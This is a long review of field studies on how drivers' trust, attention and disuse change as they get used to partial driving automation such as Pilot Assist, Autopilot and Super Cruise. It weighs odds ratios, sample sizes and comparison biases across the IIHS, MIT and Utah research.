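The total gain of half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, compared with about an eighteenth for speed control in the government study. The novices started lower, which left them more room to rise. The Utah figures cover only the 20 people who completed all four surveys. If people who disliked the car were less likely to complete them, the true rise was smaller.

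Drivers' trust rose without a matching change in their opinion of the car's performance. Their agreement that the automation made driving safer barely moved (3.60 to 3.80), and neither did their surprise at how often it malfunctioned or shut off (3.15 to 2.95). They did find it more useful, and they agreed more that it reduced the stress of driving. They may have learned when to switch it on, and so trusted it more in the situations where they used it, which would mean their trust was better calibrated. Or they may simply have grown comfortable with it, which would produce the same ratings without necessarily improving calibration.

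Drivers' answers about attention were inconsistent. Over the weeks, they agreed more that they did things unrelated to driving while the automation was on (2.60 to 3.25), and they were less uneasy about using it without watching it closely. Yet they also agreed slightly more that they were totally focused on the road. Perhaps they meant that they chose quiet moments for other tasks, or perhaps they wanted to sound responsible. It is hard to tell why from a survey.

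Strayer and colleagues tested 16 survey items and found significant trends in seven, all with p-values of .02 or .03. None would remain significant after a strict correction for running 16 tests. But chance alone should produce only about one such trend, so drivers' answers to some items probably did change, though we can't be sure about any single item.

### Whether the trust people start with matters

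Strayer and colleagues found that drivers' prior trust in automated driving was significantly related to their answers to only one of 11 questions about the experience. People with more prior trust were less likely to think the automation took the fun out of driving. A general tendency to trust technology was related to none of the answers. The researchers had expected people with more prior trust to enjoy automated driving more, pay less attention and be keener to buy it.

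Prior belief that the systems were *useful* was a much better predictor. People who held it later reported less stress, less anxiety and more enjoyment, and had stronger intentions to use and buy such systems. Drivers deciding whether to turn a system on may consider whether it will make the trip easier, not only whether they can trust it. This supports the view that disuse deserves more attention, since a system can be trustworthy and still not seem worth using.

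Strayer and colleagues were very surprised to find that trust did not appear to influence drivers' experiences. With about 30 people, though, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.36 to be statistically significant. Prior trust correlated at 0.31 with thinking the automation made travel safer, at 0.28 with enjoyment and at −0.30 with anxiety. These correlations are in the expected direction but too small for a study of this size to confirm, so the results suggest that trust had no large effect but don't rule out a smaller one. The correlations with attention were close to zero, at 0.00 for mind-wandering and 0.07 for doing other things.

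### Where the curve levels off

The ten-drive study of ACC mentioned earlier gives the clearest account of the curve's shape. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) found that trust followed the power law of learning, in which early practice brings large gains and later practice brings progressively smaller ones.

In a hypothetical example, a driver's trust is 4 after her first drive and will eventually settle at 6. If the gap halves each time the number of drives doubles, her trust is 5 after two drives, 5.5 after four and 5.75 after eight. The second drive adds 1 point, while the fifth through eighth drives together add 0.25.

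Hours of use evidently don't determine when trust changes. In the real study, trust leveled off by the end of the fifth drive, after about 185 km and 3.5 hours at the wheel. Our commuter would reach 3.5 hours on her sixth trip, before the end of her first full week. But drivers in the government study averaged nearly 150 miles (240 km) a week with both functions on, and after the first week their trust was lower than at the start and had not yet risen.

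The repeated route probably explains part of the difference, since the borrowers drove wherever they were going and kept meeting new situations. They also had to judge both steering and speed.

What drivers know beforehand can even change whether their trust rises or falls. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation that covers the same on-road work, also describes an experiment in which some drivers knew the system's limits in advance and others did not. The uninformed drivers discovered the limits only through unexpected failures, which lowered their trust over time. The borrowers in the government study had some protection against this because a researcher had told them about curves and faded lines, but many car buyers get less explanation.

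### Why later months may differ

The three longest studies ended with different trends in trust. Trust was falling slightly when Russell and colleagues collected their cars, rising when Strayer and colleagues collected theirs, and, in the third study, flat over the last five drives with ACC. None of these studies followed drivers for much more than two months, so any estimate of trust after a year of ownership would be a guess.

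There are reasons to expect trust to change differently after the first month. On their first drive, drivers mostly compare the car with what they have heard about it. During the first month, they find the faults that show up every few trips and work out when the system is worth using. By then they have seen how it handles most common situations, so only a rare failure, a new season or a software change is likely to change their minds. Their trust ratings may stay flat for months and then drop suddenly.

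The commuter's understanding of the system can also fade while her trust stays the same. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about in the owner's manual but never experienced, and they recommend periodic reminders. If the commuter reads in March that heavy rain can stop the lane camera from working, and the summer is dry, she may not remember it in the first October storm.

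The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's six-month study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, offers some support for this worry. The groups that knew little about the technology did not improve their understanding, and some understood it less well at the end than at the beginning. Their level of understanding did not predict how they handled unusual situations in a simulator, but the pandemic had reduced the sample, so this test was weak. Even if such a driver's trust rating stayed steady, her calibration could be getting worse.

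## The view that familiarity breeds inattention

Drivers could report the same level of trust for months while watching the road less and less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has been raising this concern since at least 2020, and it worked on the main studies with several researchers at MIT's AgeLab, including Reimer, Mehler and Gershon.

On this view, drivers learn to look away because nothing bad happens when they do. The first time our commuter reads a text with the automation on, the car holds its lane. She takes this as a sign that looking away is safe, and next time she may look for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she suddenly has to intervene once in 100 trips and is looking away 10% of the time. She will be looking away when she has to intervene about once in 1,000 trips, or about once every two years at her 480 trips a year. She could therefore read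 texts every day for a year and probably never have an experience that discourages her.

People who hold this view claim that drivers do more non-driving tasks with the automation on than off, that the gap widens with experience, and that growing trust is the cause. There is fairly good evidence of a gap, at least among experienced users. The evidence that it widens is much weaker, and hardly any of it tests whether trust is responsible.

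### The Volvo trial

The best-known evidence comes from ten Massachusetts volunteers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. A researcher trained them for about 90 minutes and told them to drive as they would in their own cars. Analysts then reviewed video of their driving, noting when drivers handled a phone or the car's controls and when they had both hands off the wheel.

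IIHS withdrew its first results. It had announced that drivers were more than twice as likely to show inattention with Pilot Assist after a month as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. According to a correction added to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), analysts had made errors in coding the Volvo video. The researchers recoded all of it. They also dropped ten people who had driven a Range Rover with only adaptive cruise control (ACC), because that footage had not gone through the same checks.

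The corrected figures are larger. After a month of using Pilot Assist, the ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show inattention and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, published the corrected analysis. ("Disengagement" in the title means inattention, not switching the system off.)

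The figure of 17 probably compares driving with Pilot Assist to manual driving, although IIHS describes it as a comparison with the start of the study. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed this group in *Rinse and repeat*. They reported an odds ratio for hands-off driving of 17.4 with Pilot Assist versus manual driving in the last two weeks, and 9.6 with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks versus the first two.

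Odds are the share of time something happens divided by the share of time it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. The ratio can sound dramatic when the behavior is rare. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2% in the second. Over our commuter's 24 highway minutes, that would be a rise from about 7 seconds to about a minute and a half.

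These figures are based on very little driving. The analysis covers only highway driving with usable video, which left 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist use in the first half of the month and 1.0 hour in the second, for all ten drivers combined. The drivers therefore had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes in the second half. Those episodes averaged 11 seconds, so there were only about 20 of them, and one or two people could have produced most of them. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

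### Two more groups of borrowers

*Rinse and repeat* adds ten drivers (group B) and nine drivers (group C) to the original ten (group A), all in the same two cars. The table shows the share of time drivers spent distracted by activities such as handling a phone or the car's controls, eating or grooming. The last column compares the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist on and in manual driving, with 95% intervals.

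| Group and half of the month | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted, Pilot Assist on | Distracted, driving manually | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 0.51 (0.17 to 1.51) |
| A, second | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.76) |
| B, first | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12.8% | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.70) |
| B, second | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% | 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45) |
| C, first | 18.0 | 31.8% | 15.2% | 2.25 (1.10 to 4.58) |
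| C, second | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% | 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59) |

Groups A and B grew more distracted with Pilot Assist over the month. The odds ratio for distraction in the second half compared with the first was 3.28 in group A (interval 0.96 to 11.2) and 4.37 in group B (interval 1.20 to 15.8). Group A's interval includes 1, so its increase could be due to chance. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and barely changed (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.69 to 1.21).

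In group A, the change looks more like caution wearing off than like drivers becoming reckless. These drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and by the second half they were about as distracted either way. Group B became much more distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but almost entirely through eating, grooming and similar tasks. Its use of electronics with Pilot Assist fell. Group B's 24.7% comes from only 0.6 hours of driving, so it amounts to about nine minutes, which a few meals could account for.

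Group C's results may fit the idea that inattention grows with familiarity, although they seem to contradict it. Its drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month, while group A's averaged about 16 minutes each in the whole month. If drivers relax within their first hour of use, group C would have relaxed within days, and a comparison of two-week periods would miss the change. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that a lot of driving on roads that suit the system may bring the change on sooner.

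Group C differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways, Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software, and the training had shifted from emphasizing the system's limits to emphasizing its benefits. Nine people are too few to separate these causes. But in the first half, Group C was only slightly more distracted than the others when driving manually, so its members were not simply more distractible drivers.

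IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did distracting tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, the published percentages support this only for group C. When those percentages are weighted by hours, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% of its time driving manually, and group B was distracted for between 11% and 12% of its time in both modes.

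With the same weighting, distraction across all highway driving, manual and assisted, rose from about 11% to 17% of the time in group A, mostly because of manual driving. It fell slightly in the other two groups, from 12% to 11% in group B and from 23% to 22% in group C. Group B's drivers may have been saving distracting activities, such as eating breakfast, for when Pilot Assist was on, which is a different problem from paying less attention overall.

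Drivers in group C also became significantly more likely to be distracted when driving manually (odds ratio 1.53). Drivers can get used to a borrowed car as well as to its automation. The Utah researchers found something similar among novices, who took on more non-driving tasks over time whether or not the automation was on, perhaps because they had grown comfortable multitasking in those particular cars (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023).

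Some of the apparent growth may also reflect a change in which drivers were using the system. All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second half, and Reagan and colleagues suspect that cautious drivers had tried it and stopped. More of the later hours would then come from people who liked it. The researchers attribute the change in behavior to growing trust, but their analysis includes no trust ratings.

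### Owners, novices and the three-phase model

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, compared drivers who owned their cars with drivers who had borrowed them. The researchers recorded 30 owners around Washington, DC, for about a year each. These owners said at the start that they knew and trusted their cars' systems. The borrowers were the 120 drivers in the government study, who were mostly new to automation.

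The researchers chose 200 ten-second clips of the owners driving with steering and speed assistance both on. They paired each with a clip of the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, with both systems available but off. They sampled the borrowers' driving more heavily, in 15-second clips, but did not pair the clips.

| | Owners, on | Owners, off | Borrowers, on | Borrowers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
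| Clips with a non-driving task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Time looking at something unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |

The owners' odds of doing a task that occupied their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with the systems on as with them off (1.20 to 2.74). The borrowers' odds were lower with the systems on.

Dunn and colleagues explain the contrast with a model of three phases:

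- In the novelty phase, drivers test the system in traffic and may not fully trust it. This phase probably lasts at least several weeks, so the borrowers may never have left it.
- In the post-novelty phase, drivers have a working idea of what the system does. They start to adapt their behavior, and may begin to rely on it too much.
- In the experienced phase, drivers know the system well and use it often. They have so little to do that they may become drowsy or inattentive, especially if they have had no close calls to make them careful.

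The model can explain why a problem appears in a study of owners but not in a four-week study. But the researchers did not follow anyone from one phase to the next. They inferred the phases by comparing owners with borrowers, and the two groups differed in much more than experience. The borrowers also had thorough training and unfamiliar cars. A good part of the contrast also comes from driving with the systems off, when the borrowers looked away from the road more than the owners did, which inexperience with automation doesn't obviously explain.

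The closest thing to a direct test comes from leaving out five owners who had had their cars for less than three months when they joined the study. Among all owners, the odds of doing a task with their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with the systems on as with them off. Without those five, the odds were twice as high. The model predicts an increase, but this one is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate.

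Two other findings fit the model poorly. Under the model, drowsiness should be worse among experienced users, but it appeared in 0.6% of the owners' trips and in 5.4% of the borrowers' clips with both systems on. Some of the owners' cars only nudged themselves back after drifting toward a lane line, which isn't true partial automation. The 12 Teslas definitely had lane centering, and their owners showed no particular increase in non-driving tasks with it on. But when they looked at something unrelated to driving, 9.3% of their glances lasted longer than two seconds, compared with 6.7% for owners overall.

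### Where drivers look, and why the automation is on

Glances are a more direct measure of attention than tasks, since a driver can hold a coffee while watching the road. In 2021, Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer of MIT studied where Tesla owners looked before and after Autopilot was switched off. With Autopilot on, the owners looked away from the road more often and for longer, and more often had both hands off the wheel. Reagan and colleagues point out that these owners drove hands-free far more than the Volvo borrowers.

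Drivers often switch Autopilot off because they are approaching an exit or roadworks, where they would watch the road more closely in any car. So the road may explain part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether these owners had once been more attentive. Still, Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in other cars. In *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, they report that drivers looked away for longer with automation active than with it available but off.

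In the newest analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) used four sets of naturalistic recordings. They found that drivers did non-driving tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 systems were on than when they were available but off. This strengthens the evidence that drivers are more distracted when the systems are on, but gives less support to the claim that the difference grows with experience. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the dashboard than experienced drivers did, though this may just be because they were looking for the right button.

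None of these studies randomly assigned when the automation would be on. Our commuter might switch it on because she wants to answer a message, in which case the automation didn't cause the distraction. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if a driver is going to do something else anyway, the best time may be while the automation is on. That is a fair point about messages she would have answered regardless, but it doesn't apply to those she would otherwise have left until she parked.

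### What regular users say

IIHS has also surveyed people who regularly use partial automation. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) questioned 604 of them by phone and online during 2021. The researchers asked whether drivers ever felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without having to watch the road, and what they did at least sometimes with the system on and with it off.

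| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive itself | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, on / off | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Owned the car more than 25 months | 48% | 59% | 30% |
| Aged 55 or over | 61% | 31% | 51% |

Of the Super Cruise users who said they were comfortable, 95% had free-flowing highway traffic in mind, which is where the system works best. However, 43% of comfortable Autopilot users included low-speed local roads.

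Some of these answers are hard to take literally. Six percent of the Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept at the wheel with the system *off*. If a few people answered carelessly or as a joke, the rates for rarer behaviors are too high. Others may have played down their texting. The survey also excluded anyone who never or almost never used the system, so it left out the drivers most likely to distrust it.

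The survey provides little evidence about familiarity because Mueller and colleagues did not break down the answers by length of ownership. The comparison between brands doesn't suggest that familiarity is the main influence. Autopilot users had generally owned their cars longer than Super Cruise users, yet fewer of them were comfortable letting the car drive itself.

### Brand or buyer

The gap between 53% and 12% could come from the systems or from the people who buy them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that both design and marketing contribute. Television commercials for the hands-free Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. Nissan's system lets drivers make small steering corrections, which may remind them that they are still driving.

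But the owners differed too. Super Cruise users were older, Autopilot users were younger, and both groups were about 70% male, while Nissan's users were split almost evenly between men and women. Also, 90% of the Super Cruise users answered the survey by phone, while two thirds of the Autopilot users answered online, and people may admit to different things when talking to an interviewer.

Super Cruise and Nissan users reported similar behavior when driving manually, with 12% and 10% saying they looked away for more than a few seconds. With the systems on, the figures were 54% and 22%. If Super Cruise buyers were simply more careless, they should have stood out in manual driving as well. This is some evidence that the system causes the difference, although some people may have bought Super Cruise because they wanted to look away. A trial that gave the same drivers each system in turn could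 distinguish between these explanations.

These studies also used older cars. The Volvos were 2017 models, and the owners' cars in the work by Dunn and colleagues dated from 2014 to 2017. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation* describes a new project with Virginia Tech, prompted partly by the refined software and driver monitoring that carmakers have since added. Better monitoring might keep drivers watching the road, but smoother automation gives them fewer reminders to pay attention.

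## The view that drivers adapt and stay vigilant

A driver can look away from the road more often with the automation on and still pay enough attention to notice trouble and take over in time. Researchers at MIT call this functional vigilance. Suppose our commuter has learned that her car takes the long bend smoothly but wanders where the lane lines are worn. She changes the radio station on the bend and takes the wheel before the construction zone. She may be supervising the car better than she did in her first week, though someone counting her glances away from the road might conclude that she has grown careless.

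Most of the evidence for this view comes from an MIT study of Tesla owners and a University of Utah study of novices. The Utah study also raises a problem for the evidence of inattention, because the results depend heavily on the manual driving that researchers choose as a comparison.

### Autopilot owners at MIT

Earlier research gave reason to expect that drivers would become less vigilant. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, point out that supervising automation means watching for rare, unpredictable hazards over long periods. People's attention tends to fade during such tasks. After testing drivers in a simulator, they concluded in their subtitle that failures to detect hazards are "a matter of time".

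Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT recorded 21 Teslas over 323,384 miles on real roads for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), using cameras pointed at the driver, the cabin and the road ahead. Drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of those miles, or about 112,000.

The researchers then reviewed 18,928 disengagements, moments when either the driver or the car switched Autopilot off. They found 8,729 "tricky situations" around these moments, such as a curve, another car or a wall close to the lane. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. According to Business Insider, they counted a response as late if it took more than a second.

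The MIT researchers found no late responses. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on Slashdot, reports that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in 4.5%, with the other 4.9% classed as "other". These percentages leave out 47 cases in which the car made the correction instead of the driver, according to MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019). If that description is right, those 47 cases are more informative than their number suggests, because a driver who chooses when to take over is usually ready but may be unprepared when the car acts first.

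If the 8,729 responses were independent, finding no late ones would rule out a late rate above about 1 in 2,900 with 95% confidence. But they came from only 21 cars. If one owner in ten were prone to serious lapses, a random sample of 21 owners would include none of them about 11% of the time. In *Elon Musk*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same year, Fridman called his drivers "just a small subset" and asked Musk about critics who thought a minority might still lose vigilance. Musk answered that the question would soon be moot. He expected human intervention to make the car less safe by the end of the following year, and said he would be shocked if it didn't. Tesla still requires supervision more than five years after that deadline.

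### Why the owners may have stayed ready

The MIT researchers offer two explanations. Drivers learned Autopilot's limits by using it, including in places it wasn't designed for, and tricky situations came up often enough to keep them from trusting it too much.

A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. The researchers recorded about one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. At 65 miles an hour, our commuter covers 26 miles in her 24 highway minutes, so she would take over in about two tricky situations per trip. In the previous section's invented example, she had to intervene suddenly only once in 100 trips, or about once every two and a half months. These are different kinds of event, since drivers anticipated most of the MIT situations. But a driver who deals with two on every trip is constantly reminded that the car needs her, unlike one who goes months without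 any. People who expect vigilance and people who expect inattention may disagree partly because they are imagining cars that need help at different rates.

If this explanation is right, drivers may supervise less well as the automation improves. Fewer than a quarter of the cars in the MIT study had the second generation of Autopilot hardware, and Tesla was already releasing the third in 2019. The finding therefore applies best to automation that drivers often have to correct.

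An anonymous commenter on Rei's post claimed to have been a driver in the study. He said he had learned that Autopilot did badly when coming over the top of a hill, and that he watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. This is one person's description of himself, but it illustrates the kind of learning the researchers had in mind.

### The owners and the takeovers that never happened

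*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports that MIT recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer argues that Tesla forums attract fans and shareholders, who might drive especially well in a study that could make Autopilot look good. His objection holds whatever either man's motives, though Niedermeyer admits that a falling-out on Twitter colors his view of Fridman, and Fridman says that Tesla has never funded his research and that he has never owned its cars or stock.

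Niedermeyer also complains that MIT screened its drivers and trained them better than ordinary buyers. This seems mistaken about the Tesla result. The screening and the 90-minute training were for people who borrowed MIT's own cars for a month, and the training covered Volvo's Pilot Assist and GM's Super Cruise, not Autopilot. The Tesla owners drove their own cars, many for over a year.

A harder problem is that the researchers looked only at moments when Autopilot switched off. Suppose a driver meets 100 tricky situations. She notices 95 and takes over in time. She misses the other five because she is reading a message, and the car gets through them without her. Autopilot stays on in those five, so they never enter the data, and her record is 95 out of 95. Nobody in the study crashed, so any hazards the owners missed would have ended harmlessly and left no trace. The zero is good evidence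 that these owners were in time when they took over, but much weaker evidence about how often they should have taken over and didn't.

This gap also makes the result easier to reconcile with MIT's later finding that Tesla owners looked away more often and for longer with Autopilot on. They may have chosen safe moments to look away, or the car may have handled whatever they missed.

The MIT researchers acknowledged the gap and warned against extending their findings to all Autopilot users or to other systems, because the sample was small and the judgments were subjective. Their drivers were unusually comfortable with technology and included no teenagers, and problems might take longer to appear than the study lasted. Musk had said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. This is weaker evidence against the adaptation view than it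 sounds, because experienced users presumably drive most of the Autopilot miles, so we would expect them to have most of the accidents even if they were no more careless than anyone else.

### A day each week without automation

The Utah researchers instead filmed the 30 novice commuters described earlier during their six to eight weeks with the borrowed cars. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) reports the video results. Fourteen of the commuters drove Teslas, nine Volvos, six Nissans and one a Cadillac with Super Cruise.

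On one randomly chosen workday each week, the driver was not allowed to use the automation. The researchers compared that day with a day of similar weather in the same week, when she could choose whether to use it. Analysts coded only the interstate part of each commute, 297 hours in all. When coding everything except whether the system was on, they covered its status display with painter's tape so that knowing its status wouldn't influence them.

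When drivers had the choice, they used the automation more than 70% of the time, though individuals ranged from 25% to 99%. Neither their use nor the time they took to switch the system back on changed significantly over the weeks. The researchers had encouraged drivers to use the system as often as they felt comfortable, so we can't infer from the high level of use how often buyers use it. The lack of a trend is more useful. Cooper and colleagues note that Stapel and others also found steady use on highways, between 57% and 63% over 12 weeks.

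Drivers used the automation less when driving was demanding. Use was lower on stretches with one poor condition, such as slow traffic, bad weather, roadworks or emergency vehicles, than on stretches with none, and lower still on stretches with two or more. Slow traffic was the most common of these conditions. The systems rarely shut off in bad weather, so drivers seem to have made these decisions themselves. This is the best evidence in the study that novices adjust their reliance to driving conditions.

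### Which manual driving to compare with

Drivers who switch the system off when the road gets difficult are using good judgment, but their choice makes automation look worse in an ordinary naturalistic study. Their manual driving is harder than their automated driving, and they are less likely to text on a difficult road. A researcher who compares manual and automated driving will find more texting with automation on, even if automation has no effect on texting.

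Suppose 18 of our commuter's 24 highway minutes are easy and 6 are hard. She texts for 10% of the easy time and 2% of the hard time, whether or not automation is on. She uses automation for the easy part and drives the hard part herself. A researcher would find her texting for 10% of the time with automation and 2% without it, a fivefold difference caused entirely by how hard the driving is. On a day when she drives all 24 minutes herself, she texts for 8% of the time, because that day includes both the easy and the hard minutes.

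Cooper and colleagues could make both comparisons:

| Behavior | Automation on, compared with manual driving the driver chose | Automation on, compared with assigned no-automation days | Change over the weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | More | No significant difference | Rose |
| Listening to the radio | More | More | No significant change |
| All non-driving tasks combined | More | No significant difference | Rose |
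| Signs of fatigue | More | No significant difference | No significant change |
| Fidgeting | More | No significant difference | Rose |

The first comparison seems to confirm the worry about inattention. In the second, only radio listening is clearly more common with automation, and the researchers don't consider it very dangerous. Average texting on the days without automation fell between the other two levels, as in the example. The fatigue results follow the same pattern, and Cooper and colleagues think drivers tend to switch the automation on during undemanding driving, when they are already at risk of getting tired.

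The assigned days are also an imperfect comparison, because they include hard stretches on which a driver with a choice would have switched the automation off. This is why the driver in the example texts for 8% of the time on an assigned day and 10% with automation, although automation has no effect on her. The remaining bias makes automation look slightly worse than it is, so it can't explain why the texting difference disappeared. Comparing whole days on which automation is allowed with whole days on which it is forbidden would remove this bias.

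The small sample is a more serious limitation. With 30 drivers, there could be a moderate effect even though the result wasn't significant, and average texting was somewhat higher with automation than on the assigned days. The study is good evidence against a large increase in texting, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The choice of comparison also matters for the evidence in the previous section. The Volvo trials and the studies of owners compared automated driving with manual driving, and drivers chose when to do each. Dunn and colleagues removed some of the difference in conditions by matching their clips of owners by speed and time of day, but the matched clips could still differ in other ways, such as whether a truck was drifting over the lane line. Drivers' choices are a weaker explanation for why some Volvo drivers became more distracted with Pilot Assist over a month, because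 those drivers would have had to become choosier about when to switch it on. They may have, since they used it less in the second half of the month.

### What changed over the weeks

The Utah drivers' increase in non-driving tasks (see the previous section) included more phone handling and appeared even on days when they were assigned to drive without automation. If growing trust in the automation were the cause, the increase should have been larger with the automation on. Texting showed no sign of such a difference (p = 0.80). For all tasks combined, Cooper and colleagues' table gives a p-value of .031, which would indicate a difference, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3. The .031 is therefore probably a misprint, and the researchers treat the result as showing no difference.

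Much of the increase in texting may reflect how little drivers texted in the first week, since the rate looks fairly stable after that. That week, they were new to the car and the cameras and had just finished their training, any of which could have made them more careful. Relying on the automation for most of the week may also have made them less careful on the other days. Ruling that out would require a group that never had automation.

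The warning data are less consistent with steady vigilance. Among drivers who received any warnings, the rate rose significantly over the weeks. Rates ranged from about one every half hour to nearly two a minute, and some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and touched the wheel to silence them. Cooper and colleagues interpret the increase as a more relaxed style of monitoring, but they also suggest that drivers may have been testing the system's limits.

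The warnings provide little evidence of where drivers were looking. The Tesla, Volvo and Nissan cars gave warnings when they detected too little force on the steering wheel. Only the Cadillac warned drivers who took their eyes off the road, and just one of the 30 people drove it. So the increase mostly shows that drivers held the wheel more loosely or less often. That could be a sign of inattention, but a driver can also watch the road closely with her hands in her lap.

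### Test drives before and after

The Utah project also tested attention more directly. Before and after the weeks of commuting, each person drove two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, with the automation on and with it off. A researcher rode along and recorded the driver's brain activity. Drivers also did a detection response task, usually pressing a button whenever a signal appears. Slower responses are normally a sign that driving is taking up more of a person's attention.

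In the first session, Strayer and colleagues found that people paid more attention to driving with the automation on than when driving manually. That makes sense for novices, who had to watch both the road and an unfamiliar machine. After six to eight weeks, attention with the automation on had dropped significantly on the easier highway. The brain recordings showed no evidence of lower attention or workload under automation.

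The drop on the easier highway is the project's clearest support for the view that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system. It could also reflect skill, because someone who has learned what to watch for needs less effort to supervise the car, just as an experienced driver needs less effort to change lanes. A test of spare mental capacity can't easily distinguish less effort from less care. The drop occurred only on the simpler road, which fits the idea that drivers match their attention to how demanding the driving is. But drivers also have the least reason to expect a sudden hazard on an easy road.

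### Training, cameras and unwatched days

The Utah drivers were better prepared than most buyers. They received spoken, written and video instruction, then practiced on the road for an hour with someone giving them feedback. They may have started with knowledge of the automation's limits that an ordinary owner would gain only after a scare, if at all. They also had to drive alone and obey the law, and they knew a camera was recording them.

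The camera was present every day, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between days much, but it could hide a real effect of automation on texting. If drivers rarely text because they are being filmed, that effect would be hard to detect.

The analysts coded one ordinary day a week, so a lapse on a day when automation was allowed had about a one in four chance of falling on a coded day. This matters little for common behavior such as texting, since the days were chosen at random, but it makes rare lapses easy to miss. The analysts also had video from 30 drivers in the third week but only 12 in the eighth, partly because some people finished after six weeks. The study could not have recorded any change that begins after two months of commuting.

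## The view that annoyance and disuse are the larger problem

On the third view, the more common failure is that drivers find a system irritating or not worth the trouble and leave it off. They then lose whatever it could have done for them, and it doesn't matter how closely they would have watched the road while using it. There is good evidence that many drivers once switched off lane warnings and that a sizable minority of owners rarely use the automation they bought, but it is less clear how much these drivers lose.

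Our commuter could leave automation unused in three ways. She could switch off lane departure warning in the settings menu, and in many cars it stays off until someone turns it back on. She could have lane centering and never turn it on. Or she could use lane centering on the highway and turn it off at the construction zone.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, distinguish switching a system off temporarily from avoiding it altogether, but they call both "disuse" because they think the first may lead to the second. That may be true, but their interviews didn't follow anyone over time. Leaving a system off where it wouldn't help, such as at a construction zone, also may not be disuse.

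### Trust in each feature after real use

In an early IIHS trial, 54 of the institute's employees drove a Toyota Prius, Honda Civic, Audi Q7 or Infiniti QX60 for up to several weeks, covering a combined 33,584 miles. They then rated their agreement with five statements about trust for each feature, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the answers.

| Feature | Average trust |
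|---|---|
| Side-view assist, which warns of a car in the blind spot | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | 0.71 |
| ACC | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping, which steers | 0.20 |

A score of 0.98 means that the typical answer was "agree". A driver who agreed with one statement and was neutral about the other four would score 0.20, so the employees barely trusted active lane keeping. They didn't distrust it on average, though an average near zero can also result from a split between people who liked it and people who didn't.

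Trust in ACC varied by car, from 0.30 in the Honda to 0.93 in the Infiniti. More than 80% of the complaints about the Honda's ACC concerned how it worked. The results for forward collision warnings fit less well with the idea that annoyance destroys trust. Honda drivers reported at least one such warning in 70% of their daily reports, compared with 10% to 18% in the other cars, yet trust in the feature didn't differ significantly between cars. Perhaps drivers can trust a warning and still be tired of hearing it. The study also had only 54 drivers across the four cars, all of whom worked for a road safety institute, and they rated their trust only at the end.

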